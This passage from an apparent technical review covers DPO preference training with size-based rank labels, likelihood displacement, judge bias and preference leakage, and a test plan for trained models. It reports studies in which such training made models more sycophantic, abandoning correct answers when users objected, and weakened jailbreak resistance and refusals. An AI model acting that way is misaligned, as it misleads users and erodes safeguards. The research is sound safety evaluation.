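The next experiment closes that gap by having the student, Llama 3.1 8B, write the chosen answers. Llama 3.2 3B wrote the rejected ones, so the labels depended only on model size. Both models answered the same 50,000 prompts, always picking the most probable next word.

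| Training | Average of eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| SFT on its own answers | 62.7 |
| DPO, own answers over the 3B model's | 64.3 |
| DPO, the 3B model's answers over its own | 63.2 |

The reversed control is the most informative row. It uses the same prompts, answers and algorithm, so if DPO helped for some reason unrelated to quality, reversing the labels should have made no difference, but it made a difference of 1.1 points. The gain over the untrained model is only 0.4 points on eight benchmarks, which would be weak evidence without the control.

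Based on Arena scores, voters would agree with only about 60% of these labels. The student still improved, which fits the idea that a modest majority of correct labels is enough when there are 50,000 labels in total.

### The full-scale comparison with Tülu 3

Tülu 3 is an open post-training recipe for Llama 3.1 models. Its developers made the preference data by collecting answers from strong models, such as Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, and having GPT-4o score them. Geng and colleagues estimate that the scoring cost about $10,000. They trained the recipe's 8-billion-parameter SFT model on the same prompts, but replaced all the answers with those of two small models and labelled the larger model's answer as the preferred one. Generating the answers took about 6% of the original computation.

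| Preference data | Chosen model's own average | Student's average |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's judged answers | | 63.0 |

The averages cover 11 benchmarks. On these averages, the cheap data matched the expensive data. The 0.4-point lead comes entirely from AlpacaEval 2, where the scores were 36.1 and 32.8. Without that benchmark, both students average 66.1, up from 61.7 before preference training.

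The claim that the chosen answers were weak needs qualifying. Qwen 2.5 3B has the same average score as the student, but it leads on 7 of the 11 benchmarks and scores 63.1 on MATH, about twice the student's 31.2. On those seven, the student could learn from a stronger model in the ordinary way.

Better evidence for the hypothesis comes from benchmarks where the chosen model was weaker than the student. On IFEval, which checks whether an answer obeys explicit instructions such as a word limit, Qwen 2.5 3B scored 64.0 and Qwen 2.5 1.5B scored 44.2, while the student scored 71.3 before training and 78.6 after. Training on the weakest pair, which preferred Qwen 2.5 1.5B's answers to the 0.5B model's, raised the student's score on GSM8K, the school maths test, from 76.0 to 79.8, although Qwen 2.5 1.5B itself scores only 66.2.

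Geng and colleagues also tested how much a judge would add by having GPT-4o relabel the pairs from the two larger Qwen models. Its labels matched the size labels 80.5% of the time and reversed them for about 50,000 pairs. This barely changed the student's average score, which was 62.9 with GPT-4o's labels and 63.4 with size labels. With GPT-4o's labels, the student did better on TruthfulQA (62.4 against 57.7) but worse on AlpacaEval 2, probably because it wrote longer answers and that benchmark corrects for length.

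The result held for a second student, OLMo 2 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Preference pairs written by the same two Qwen models raised its score from 50.0 to 55.0, and the institute's own judged data raised it to 54.8.

### Choosing the two models

The size of the delta mattered more than the quality of the chosen answer. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o grade a sample of each model's answers from 1 to 5. The student's average rose with the difference between the two models' grades up to about 0.55, then levelled off. Improving the quality of the chosen answers helped until it roughly matched the student's own level, but very little beyond that.

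Training on two of the 21 datasets made the student worse. In both, the 72B model wrote the chosen answers, and the 32B or 14B model wrote the rejected ones. DPO rewards a growing difference between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, so its loss can fall while both become less likely, provided the rejected answer's probability falls faster. Geng and colleagues saw both probabilities fall on these two datasets. They suspect the student was learning to avoid answers that were all better than its own.

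Another reason not to pair the top model on a leaderboard with the one just below it is that the rejected answers may be ones the student should learn from. A good source of rejected answers is clearly worse than the source of the chosen ones and preferably no better than the student.

### Why two misleading teachers can still help

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a classifier that answers yes or no according to which side of a plane an input falls on. Each classifier has a direction $\theta$ in $d$ dimensions, and the classifier with direction $\theta^*$ is always right. Because the inputs are spread evenly in every direction, a classifier's accuracy depends only on the angle between $\theta$ and $\theta^*$. An angle of 0° gives 100% accuracy, 36° gives 80% and 90° gives 50%.

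Two teachers label every input. Let $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of their angles from $\theta^*$, with $\alpha_c > \alpha_r$, so that the chosen teacher is the more accurate one. Training raises the probability of the chosen teacher's label and lowers that of the rejected teacher's. Where the teachers agree, the two pushes cancel. Averaged over all inputs, the student moves in the direction

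$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert} - \frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}$$

The part of $v$ that points towards the truth has length $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive however bad the teachers are. Suppose they are right only 47% and 40% of the time, so their cosines are about −0.1 and −0.3. A student that imitated either of them would move away from the truth, but −0.1 − (−0.3) is +0.2, so the difference still points towards it.

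The rest of $v$ comes from the teachers' errors. If $\alpha_0$ is the cosine of the student's own angle, the student is sure to improve at first when

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0, e_v\rangle$$

where $e_0$ and $e_v$ are the parts of the student's direction and of $v$ that are perpendicular to $\theta^*$. The right-hand side is large only if the difference between the teachers reinforces mistakes the student already makes. The theorem assumes that the teachers' errors point in random directions, and in a space with many dimensions two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, which makes the right-hand side close to zero. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, Geng and colleagues calculate that at least 90% of teacher pairs would help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

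The improvement the theorem predicts may be tiny. If the errors of that same student and its two teachers are all exactly perpendicular to one another, the student's accuracy peaks at 80.2%. With further training it falls towards 57%, below both teachers, because the student ends up following $v$, which consists mostly of errors. If the two teachers err in the same direction, most of the error cancels in the subtraction, and the peak is about 87%. Real models are not linear classifiers, but this is a decent argument for taking both models from one family, as Geng and colleagues did.

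It also shows that a bad habit that is stronger in the larger model stays in $v$ on every prompt, while one that both models share equally cancels.

### When the answers give away their author

With only two models, the same model writes every chosen answer, so any habit that distinguishes it from the other predicts the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for how well. If the chosen model shows some feature in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the rejected model in a share $p_r$, somebody who looks only at that feature can guess the label with accuracy

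$$\text{Acc} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%. A rule that picks the answer with bullet points, and guesses when both or neither have them, will identify the larger model's answer 75% of the time. The student can then reduce its loss by learning to write bullet points. Adding more prompts doesn't help, because the larger model still uses bullet points more often on the new prompts.

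Real pairs can be even easier to tell apart. Qwen3-4B wrote a longer answer than Qwen3-0.6B in 82% of pairs. In a judged dataset with answers from many models, the chosen answer was the longer one in 55% of pairs. Two OLMo 2 models wrote answers of similar length, but a simple classifier that used only formatting could still separate the maths answers of one OLMo 2 pair well.

Curci and colleagues regenerated the answers in that judged dataset several times, each time with a single pair of models, and trained students on the original and regenerated versions. An OLMo 2 1B student gained 4.8 points on average over four benchmarks with the judged answers and lost 0.1 with the single-pair answers. Six other students, from 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, also did worse with answers from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B than with the original data. Yet during training the students learned to rank chosen answers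 above rejected ones far more reliably on the single-pair data, as one would expect if they were learning the habits of the models that wrote the answers.

This contradicts the close match that Geng and colleagues found, and neither paper establishes why. Answer length may be part of the reason. In Geng and colleagues' best dataset, the chosen answers were shorter on average than the rejected ones (709 tokens against 777), so the student couldn't do well just by writing more. Curci and colleagues did not include the model pair behind that dataset, Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B, among their single pairs. For now, developers can't assume that a result from one successful pair will hold for others.

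A larger pool of models helps somewhat, even without a judge. Curci and colleagues ranked models by their scores on instruction-following, maths and coding benchmarks and sorted them into three tiers. For each prompt, they drew two tiers at random, then one model from each, and marked the answer from the higher-tier model as chosen. Nine models supplied the answers, so the chosen answers did not all share one model's traits.

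Compared with the average single pair, the tiers raised the average gain from 0.8 to 2.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and from 0.6 to 1.5 for Qwen2 1.5B. A third student gained a little, and Mistral 7B gained nothing on average. The judged data still did clearly better, but the tiers require almost nothing extra and are a more sensible default than one fixed pair.

### Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on OLMo 2's successors, describes using this method to train the released Think models, which reason at length before they answer. Further SFT on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B made the student worse, so the developers paired those answers with worse ones and trained with DPO. They report that this improved the model on a wide range of benchmarks. The first of the two conditions held here, since copying Qwen3 32B's answers hurt the student, although Qwen3 32B is hardly a weak model.

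About half the preference data for the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, which answers without long reasoning, had rank labels. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that the data comprised 125,000 pairs with Qwen3-32B's response as chosen and Qwen3-0.6B's as rejected, 125,000 pairs from a pool of 23 models judged by GPT-4.1, and 10,000 multi-turn pairs.

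Blank and colleagues looked for the source of the model's sycophancy, its tendency to give up a correct answer when the user objects. They asked each model 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it could answer correctly, replied with objections such as "Are you sure?", and counted how often it switched to a wrong answer. The rate was 12% after SFT and 32% after DPO.

They then retrained the student on parts of the data:

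| DPO data | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 12% |
| Full dataset | 32% |
| Size-labelled pairs only | 35% |
| Size-labelled pairs with the labels reversed | 0.6% |

The judged pairs alone produced less than half the increase that the full dataset did. Qwen3-32B gives in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and the student learned this difference along with the difference in quality. Across 15 pairs of models, the ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the student's sycophancy rate.

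Reading the data would not have revealed the problem. Only 11 of the roughly 260,000 pairs involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed the model wrongly giving in. Using an automated method to remove the 60,000 most suspicious pairs didn't reduce the sycophancy. A different student also became more sycophantic when Blank and colleagues regenerated Tülu 3's preference data with the two Qwen models. Its sycophancy more than doubled, whereas the original judged data had slightly lowered it.

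Geng and colleagues had seen a similar effect on safety. Their best student's average score for resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, fell from 90.1 to 74.7. They point out that Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5B model, so the pairs favoured the model that was worse at resisting jailbreaks. That can't be the whole explanation, because the score also fell, to 82.0, with pairs from the two Llama models, the larger of which is harder to jailbreak. Training on Tülu 3's judged data lowered it to 79.1, and Geng and colleagues suspect that the prompts all these datasets share are responsible.

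Before training, a developer can check for such differences by giving both models the same tests of sycophancy and jailbreak resistance. Blank and colleagues recommend choosing models with similar sycophancy rates, and add that having a judge choose from a large pool is a realistic way to get them. Using a judge loses some of the savings that made rank labels attractive.

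## Why a better-or-worse signal need not teach the right answer

The DPO loss gives no reason to expect that enough comparisons will eventually teach a model what is correct. Some students trained on rank labels did end up better at school maths than the models that wrote their training answers, although nobody had checked those answers.

### What the loss leaves open

Suppose the prompt is 17 × 24. The correct answer is 408, but one model in the pool answers 418 and another answers 508. A judge sensibly prefers 418 because it is off by 10 rather than 100. Before training, the student gives the correct answer 30% of the time and each of the two wrong answers 20% of the time. DPO on this pair could lead to any of the three outcomes below.

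| | 408 (correct) | 418 (chosen) | 508 (rejected) | Other wrong answers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% | 0.69 |
| Student copies the chosen answer | 10% | 72% | 9% | 9% | 0.59 |
| Student moves to the correct answer | 62% | 16% | 2% | 20% | 0.59 |
| Student moves to other wrong answers | 10% | 16% | 2% | 72% | 0.59 |

In all three outcomes, 418 has become eight times as likely as 508. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is therefore $-\log\sigma(0.1 \times \log 8)$ each time. The probability of 408 doesn't appear in the formula, so any change in it depends on how the student generalises from the pair.

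The loss also has no stopping point unless the verdicts on a pair vary. The push on a pair is proportional to $\sigma(-\beta\,[c(y_w) - c(y_l)])$, which is 0.5 at the start and still 0.45 when 418 is eight times as likely as 508. It shrinks as the gap widens but never reaches zero. If 80% of judges preferred 418 and 20% preferred 508, the loss would be lowest when the bracket reached $\log(4)/\beta$, or about 14. Under a rank label the same model always wins, so training keeps widening the gap until the developer stops it.

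Comparisons can locate a correct answer if whoever makes them already knows it. If the labels always favour the closer number, a preference for 418 over 508 means the answer is below 463, and a preference for 398 over 298 means it is above 348. Enough such pairs would narrow the range to 408. But a leaderboard rank doesn't measure distance from the truth on a particular question, and DPO doesn't calculate these bounds.

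### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

The chosen answer's probability fell in two of the three outcomes above. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement and show that it can happen with a single prompt and one-word answers. They asked small models whether they agreed with a statement, fine-tuned them briefly on the preferred word, and then ran DPO on one pair.

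When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to as little as 3%. This was harmless, because the words that gained most were variants such as a lower-case "yes". When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1%, and the opposite answer, "Yes", was among the words that became more likely.

Razin and colleagues trace the problem to pairs whose two answers are too similar. "No" and "Never" share most of their meaning, so subtracting one from the other cancels what they share, and the remaining direction can point towards a word with the opposite meaning. When they used preference pairs to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts, the same effect lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose answers had the most similar internal representations prevented the drop.

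*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the probabilities of both chosen and rejected answers fall on test prompts as well as on the training pairs.

Adding an SFT term to the loss gives the student a fixed target, the chosen answer. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, needed one when they trained a student to search for information in a strict format. Under DPO, the share of correctly formatted answers fell from 97% to 83%. ORPO, which combines a preference loss with SFT on the chosen answer, brought it back to 97%. But in the arithmetic example, that target would pull the student towards 418.

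### From three headings to 81

Geng and colleagues' experiment with bold headings shows how far a student model can go when it learns which way to change but not when to stop. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on answers with set numbers of headings, then counted the headings it wrote for new prompts.

| Training | Headings in the training answers | Average headings afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 5.9 |
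| SFT | 9 | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 3 over 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO | 2 over 3 | 1.1 |

SFT on answers with three headings brought the student down towards three. DPO, which paired answers with three headings and answers with two, raised the average to 81.1, and almost every word became a heading. No training answer had more than three, so no pair showed that 81 is worse than six. Reversing the pairs took the student below the two headings in the chosen answers, while pairs with equal numbers barely changed its behaviour. (SFT on nine headings also overshot, so a fixed target is no guarantee of stopping in the right place.)

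Geng and colleagues count the 81 headings as support for their hypothesis because for this test they defined more headings as better, though a user would find the answers unreadable.

Whether a better-or-worse signal makes a student more correct depends on what the student learns to do more of. A habit such as checking each step can increase a lot before it does harm, and the student gets more answers right as it increases. But a numerical question may have only one right answer, such as 408. If a student learned to give lower numbers because 418 was preferred over 508, its answers would fall past 408 and keep falling.

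The linear classifier in Geng and colleagues' proof also gets worse if it is trained for too long. They call the best training length a "sweet spot". A developer can find it only by testing the student on something other than the pairs.

### Wrong answers chosen over correct ones

If the direction can be useful when both answers are wrong, it might not matter much which answer, if either, is correct. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Decomposing the Delta*. They paired Nemotron-4B's solutions to 3,500 maths problems in four ways: correct over incorrect, correct over correct, incorrect over incorrect, and incorrect over correct. They then trained Nemotron-8B on each set with DPO.

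The student model averaged about 71.1% on seven maths tests before training and between 71.9% and 73.0% afterwards, depending on which solutions it was trained to prefer. It scored highest when trained to prefer correct solutions to incorrect ones, and lowest when both solutions in each pair were incorrect. It still scored above its starting point when trained to prefer incorrect solutions to correct ones.

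Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning. A solution can set up the problem well and proceed logically, then get the last multiplication wrong. They had a model rate solutions from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including the accuracy of the calculations and "step coherence", or whether each step follows from the one before. In another experiment, they paired answers from a 32-billion-parameter model, marked as better, with answers from a 3-billion-parameter model, and kept only the pairs with the largest differences in these ratings. Training on 5,000 such pairs worked about as well as training on all 16,500, and step coherence was the most reliable basis for choosing them.

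This account doesn't fit the four-way experiment well. One model wrote all the solutions, and its wrong solutions presumably contained worse reasoning on average than its correct ones, so training the student to prefer the wrong ones should have made its reasoning worse. Lee and colleagues don't report quality ratings for the four sets, so it is unclear whether the chosen solutions in the reversed set were better in some other way. When Geng and colleagues reversed their size labels, the student did get worse.

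The differences may also be noise. The average gives equal weight to each test, and two of the seven are AIME competition sets with only 30 problems each. Judging by the sizes of the tests, each average probably has a standard error of 0.5 to 0.7 points. The highest and lowest of four identical students would then typically differ by 1.0 to 1.5 points, and the gap among the four trained students was 1.1. The experiment therefore can't establish that one combination is better than another.

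The gains over the untrained student are only slightly better supported. The largest, 1.9 points, is about two to two and a half standard errors of the difference, and the smallest, 0.8 points, is about one. All four gains also depend on the same measurement of the untrained student, so an unluckily low score would make every combination look helpful. Lee and colleagues kept the best-performing checkpoint from each run, which would inflate the gains if they chose it using the same tests. They also report no repeated training runs.

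On two science and theorem tests, the results ranged from 56.6% when the student was trained to prefer incorrect solutions over correct ones to 57.3% when it was trained to prefer correct ones. The untrained student's separate scores average about 56.7%, so training it to prefer incorrect solutions gave no gain on these tests. The safest conclusion is that mislabelling the final answer did surprisingly little damage in this small experiment, with a student that already solved most of the problems.

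### Training only on wrong answers

In *Varying Shades of Wrong*, Yao, Ding and colleagues (2025) built training data that contained no correct answers. They had Llama 3 8B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o answer each question ten times, discarded the correct answers, and asked a judge model which of two wrong answers was less wrong. In one task, the model has to find the shortest route through a network. If the shortest route has length 5, an answer of 8 is less wrong than an answer of 11.

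Averaged over all the methods tested, the judgments were right 55.3% of the time. The best method was right 70.9% of the time. It had GPT-4o score the answers from 0 to 5 and kept only the 10% of pairs with the largest score gaps. GPT-4o was much worse at ranking its own wrong answers than at ranking those of the other two models.

Yao and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 4,000 wrong-over-wrong pairs. Accuracy rose by 4.5 points on average across their set-ups and by 7.0 points in the best one. The table shows the best set-up alongside training on pairs that put a correct answer over a wrong one.

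| Task | Before training | Wrong answers only | Correct over wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked facts with three blanks, multiple choice | 55.5% | 56.5% | 78.7% |
| Commonsense, multiple choice | 66.9% | 67.7% | 71.1% |
| Shortest route | 14.2% | 30.3% | 26.8% |
| Biographies | 2.7% | 12.9% | not tested |

Almost all of the 7-point gain comes from the two tasks without answer options. Each test set had only about 62 questions, except the routes set, which had 38, and each result comes from a single training run. The one-point gains on the multiple-choice tasks are therefore not evidence of improvement, but the 16-point gain on routes is harder to dismiss. A biography counted as correct if Wikipedia passages supported more than 90% of its claims, and a student model can reach that level partly by leaving out low-confidence claims.

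More accurate labels didn't lead to larger gains in accuracy. Yao and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.002 between the two. The average gain was 4.9 points when they labelled the pairs with the true measure of wrongness, and 7.0 when they used GPT-4o's noisier scores. If the student model had improved by learning which wrong answer was closer to the right one, more accurate labels should have produced larger gains.

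Some of the gain may come from learning to write solutions in the expected form. The paper lists its student as the base version of Llama 3 8B, which has had no post-training and so would have a lot to learn about form.

The method was also fragile. Without further tuning, one alternative to DPO collapsed in all six set-ups on network problems that included the routes, and another did so in four.

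### Bringing out ability or adding it

These results may arise because training on pairs brings out ability that the student already has but uses unreliably. Or the difference between two poor answers may carry information that neither answer contains, and the student may learn from it to solve problems it could not solve before.

Bringing out existing ability can produce large gains. Suppose a student solves a problem in 2% of attempts. In 100 attempts it has an 87% chance of solving it at least once, since $1 - 0.98^{100} = 0.87$. Training that raises the rate to 20% makes the student ten times as accurate on that problem without showing it anything it couldn't already produce. Similarly, in the route task, the student found the shortest route in 14.2% of attempts before training, and Yao and colleagues had to discard its correct answers to build their dataset.

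Results from Geng and colleagues point the same way. They trained their Tülu 3 student to prefer Llama 3.2 3B's answers to those of the 1B model:

| Test | Llama 3.2 3B | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school maths | 75.7 | 76.0 | 81.5 |
| MATH, competition problems | 39.6 | 31.2 | 40.9 |
| MMLU, multiple-choice academic knowledge | 62.9 | 66.1 | 68.8 |
| PopQA, factual recall | 19.4 | 29.6 | 30.3 |

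The largest gains were in maths, where better reasoning can turn a wrong answer into a correct one. Scores barely moved on PopQA, which asks for facts such as a person's occupation, because careful reasoning does little to help a student model that hasn't learned the fact. MMLU is a partial exception, but its questions offer four options, so a student can sometimes reason its way to an answer it has only partly learned. Lee and colleagues found that a student trained only on maths pairs also improved at programming, which is easier to explain if the student already had the ability.

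On GSM8K, the student also finished well above the models that wrote its training answers. Sun and colleagues report the same pattern with newer models. They trained Qwen3-8B on answers from three pairs of models that all score below it. They trained a separate set of LoRA weights for each pair, then combined the three sets.

The combined weights raised the student's average on four reasoning tests by 6.8 points, compared with 4.7 for the best single pair. With four pairs of models on search tasks, the gain was 7.3 points, compared with 3.0 for the best pair. Training on all the data at once did worse than training on the best single pair, and training on the pairs one after another left the student worse than before training.

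Outperforming the source models doesn't show which explanation is right, because a student that already had the ability would also outperform them once training made it more reliable. In the search tasks, the student retrieves documents that contain the facts, so even a large gain needn't mean it learned new ones. *Olmo 3* describes preference tuning as driving "capability gains beyond what SFT alone can provide", which could be true under either explanation.

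The best argument that differences can add something new is Geng and colleagues' proof, in which a linear classifier improves by learning from two teachers that are both less accurate than it is. The classifier has no hidden ability to bring out, so the new information comes from the ranking of the teachers. Somebody had to know which teacher was more accurate, and that knowledge makes each disagreement between them weak evidence about the truth. The same could happen in a language model, but the proof guarantees only a small improvement.

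A pair can also teach a new fact if the chosen answer contains it. Otherwise, the evidence suggests that the larger gains come mainly from abilities the student already had. A developer can check this by taking the questions that a student gets right only after training and having the untrained student answer each one 100 times. If the untrained student sometimes answers correctly, training made those correct answers more frequent.

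### Questions no model in the pool can answer

If no model in the pool answers a question correctly, the outcome depends on whether the student can work out the answer. Suppose the question is the temperature at which water boils at 3,000 metres, and the pool's only answers are 80°C and 85°C. A student that knows how air pressure falls with height, and how the boiling point depends on pressure, could calculate the true figure of about 90°C. Training that makes it work more carefully might lead it to do so.

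Careful reasoning won't produce a fact the student has never learned, such as the name of a village's mayor in 1931. Yao and colleagues tried wrong-over-wrong training on medical exam questions and college science problems, and it didn't help. Medical accuracy went from 56.6% to between 54.8% and 56.5%, and science accuracy from 10.5% to between 6.8% and 10.8%. They attribute this to the lack of clear degrees of wrongness in these subjects. Missing knowledge would produce the same result, at least on the medical questions.

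A rank label is especially unhelpful here because the developer attaches it even when both models are guessing. Even if the guesses are equally bad, they still differ in length, formatting and tone. Curci and colleagues point out that such differences can be invisible in the dataset as a whole. If the larger model uses more bullet points in maths and fewer in coding, these differences may cancel out overall, but the student can still learn each one. On questions that neither model can answer, the student may therefore learn only to guess in the larger model's style.

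Comparisons can still teach a student to be less confident. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, training on wrong answers reduced the gap between the student's confidence and its accuracy by 4.4 points on average. A developer could go further and mark "I don't know" as chosen over a confident guess. But the developer would need to know which questions the pool can't answer, and such a question looks easy when every model gives the same wrong answer.

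## Testing the trained model and adding answers known to be correct

After Wang and colleagues trained their Llama student on a pool's answers and verdicts, it won far more chat comparisons, raising its Arena-Hard score from 19.5 to 48.3, but it became worse at programming. An appendix gives both main students' scores on four tests with known answers: MMLU (academic knowledge), HumanEval (programming), GPQA (multiple-choice science questions) and MATH (competition problems).

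| Accuracy (%) | Llama before | After SFT | After DPO | Gemma before | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 70.9 | 68.5 | 68.6 | 73.8 | 73.6 | 73.8 |
| HumanEval | 66.7 | 57.9 | 53.5 | 63.4 | 60.9 | 63.3 |
| GPQA | 22.7 | 26.3 | 34.3 | 29.3 | 28.3 | 30.8 |
| MATH | 51 | 48 | 49 | 50 | 52 | 52 |
| Average | 52.7 | 50.2 | 51.4 | 54.1 | 53.7 | 54.9 |

Wang and colleagues describe a slight decline during SFT, then a recovery during DPO. Llama's recovery depends on GPQA, since its average on the other three tests fell at both stages, from 62.9% to 58.2% and then 57.1%. They write in the main text that the method doesn't harm maths or coding, which fits Gemma's results but not Llama's. Gemma's changes are all small enough to be noise.

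The rise on GPQA is weak evidence that the model got better at science. The untrained Llama scored below the 25% that guessing would give, so some of the gain may come from learning to answer in the expected form. The scores correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 198, the size of GPQA's hardest subset, so the gain during DPO was 16 questions.

Llama's score fell by the equivalent of about 22 of HumanEval's 164 problems. The paper doesn't explain why. Llama may have lost some coding ability while training mostly on chat, or it may have started to surround its code with explanations that the test can't run. A developer could tell which by reading a few dozen failures.

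### How a judge's score can rise on its own

A judge model compares whole answers, and correctness is only one of the qualities that affect its verdict. In *Style over Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) measured how much each quality counted by using GPT-4o-mini to compare models' answers to the Arena-Hard prompts with GPT-4's, overall and on five criteria. The top model, a Llama 3 8B fine-tuned on synthetic data, scored 67.8 overall, where 50 means level with GPT-4. It scored 73.9 for completeness and 72.8 for style, but 54.4 for correctness and 17.0 for conciseness.

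They then altered this model's answers and had the judge compare them again. Changing one important fact in every answer lowered the score by 13%, shortening the answers lowered it by 63%, and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%. The comparison is a little unfair because one changed fact leaves most of an answer intact, while sarcasm affects every sentence. Still, a student that got an important fact wrong in every answer would keep most of its score.

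Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard scores had a correlation of 0.81 with Chatbot Arena, but only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests with known answers. With so few models, the 95% interval around 0.40 runs from about −0.4 to 0.9, so these figures show only that a high judge score can't replace the other tests.

### Judges that favour their own students

A few months later, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) described in *Preference Leakage* how a judge tends to prefer a student model that learned from the judge's own answers, or from those of a related model. This bias matters more when the training data comes from other models.

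They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and trained a separate student on each set of answers. Then they compared the students in pairs, with the teachers as judges. Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives the student of teacher $i$. The preference leakage score for two teachers is

$$\text{PLS} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii} - \bar{W}_i}{\bar{W}_i} + \frac{W_{jj} - \bar{W}_j}{\bar{W}_j}\right)$$

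where $\bar{W}_i$ is the average of the win rates that the two judges give student $i$. If each judge gives its own student 60% and the other judge gives that student 40%, the score is 20%.

| Teachers, who also judge | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

In the last row, GPT-4o and Llama agree about each other's students. They would agree if both were neutral, but also if they shared a preference that Gemini lacks, so a judge from a different company is not always independent.

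Li and colleagues also varied how closely the judge was related to the teacher. When GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro replaced the teachers as judges, the Mistral students' score fell from 23.6% to 8.9%. With the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, it fell to 2.8%. The score was still about 20% when the teacher was a small model trained on the judge's answers. This is a problem for anyone using a pool of open models, since their makers rarely disclose whose answers they trained on.

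SFT on the teacher's answers caused much more leakage than DPO, where the teacher only chose between two answers. The leakage score was 23.6% after SFT and 5.2% after DPO. For SFT, the score also rose steadily with the share of the teacher's answers in the training data, and there was no threshold below which the share was safe.

Much of the bias comes from style. In a later test with Gemini 2.0 as a judge, rewriting the answers to remove their style but keep their content cut the GPT–Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was lowest on maths questions and higher on writing and programming. The judges were no better than chance at recognising their own students' answers, so asking a judge whether it is biased would not help. Correcting a judge's scores with a separate set of labelled examples reduced a measure of favouritism from 17.8 to 7.3 in comparisons that people had also judged.

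### A test plan

A developer should run the same tests on the student before training, after SFT and after DPO, so they can trace any drop in performance to one stage.

1. **Chat comparisons.** The main judge should come from a family outside the pool, and should not have chosen any of the training data, as Arena Learning's judge did. Running a related judge as well is useful, because the gap between the two scores gives a rough idea of the leakage.
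2. **Tests with known answers.** These should include subjects that the training prompts barely cover, because a loss there is easy to miss.
3. **Facts and safety.** The student should answer short factual questions, face jailbreak attempts, and hear "Are you sure?" after correct answers. Size-labelled pairs have made students worse on the last two while their average scores rose.
4. **Human reading.** People should read a sample of answers without knowing which version of the student wrote them. Even if they find no false claim in 100 answers, up to 3% of the student's answers could contain one, since $0.97^{100}$ is about 5%.

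If the chat score and the scores on tests with known answers both rise, the student has probably improved in substance. If only the chat score rises, its answers may be clearer or merely longer, and the human readers can help decide which. If the chat score rises but accuracy falls, as with Llama's coding, the developer has to decide whether the intended users would accept the trade. If scores improve only with the related judge, the likely cause is leakage.

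These tests show whether the student improved, but not whether the pool caused the improvement. Finding the cause requires controls, which are extra students trained with one part of the method changed.

| Control | Training data | If it does as well as the full method |
|---|---|---|
| Best single teacher | The best pool member's answers, or a merge of several of its drafts | The other models are unnecessary |
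| Random teacher | One pool member's answer to each prompt, picked at random | Merging or selecting adds nothing |
| Reversed labels | The same preference pairs with chosen and rejected swapped | The labels did not cause the gain |
| Equal-quality pairs | Two equally good answers from one model, labelled at random | The gain comes from the prompts or from DPO itself |

If the student with reversed labels gets worse than it was before training, the labels contain information about what the test measures. If it improves, but by less than the student with normal labels, both explanations are partly right. A useful variant of the equal-quality control pairs answers from two equally good models and always marks the same model's answer as chosen. Any gain must then come from that model's habits, and will probably appear first in the judge's scores.

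Wang and colleagues trained control students on a random teacher's answers and on single teachers' answers, but report only their chat scores. The paper therefore doesn't show whether merging caused Llama's loss in coding or whether any SFT on those prompts would have. A developer should run these controls through the whole test plan. The developer should also train each student at least twice with different random seeds, because a difference of two points on 500 prompts is within the noise.

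### Filtering the pool's answers with a verifier

The simplest way to add answers known to be correct is to check the pool's answers before training the student on them. For a programming problem, every model in the pool writes a solution, and the developer runs the unit tests on each one. The aggregator merges only the solutions that pass, and the developer runs the tests again on the merged version because merging can break working code. If no solution passes, the developer leaves the problem out of the SFT data.

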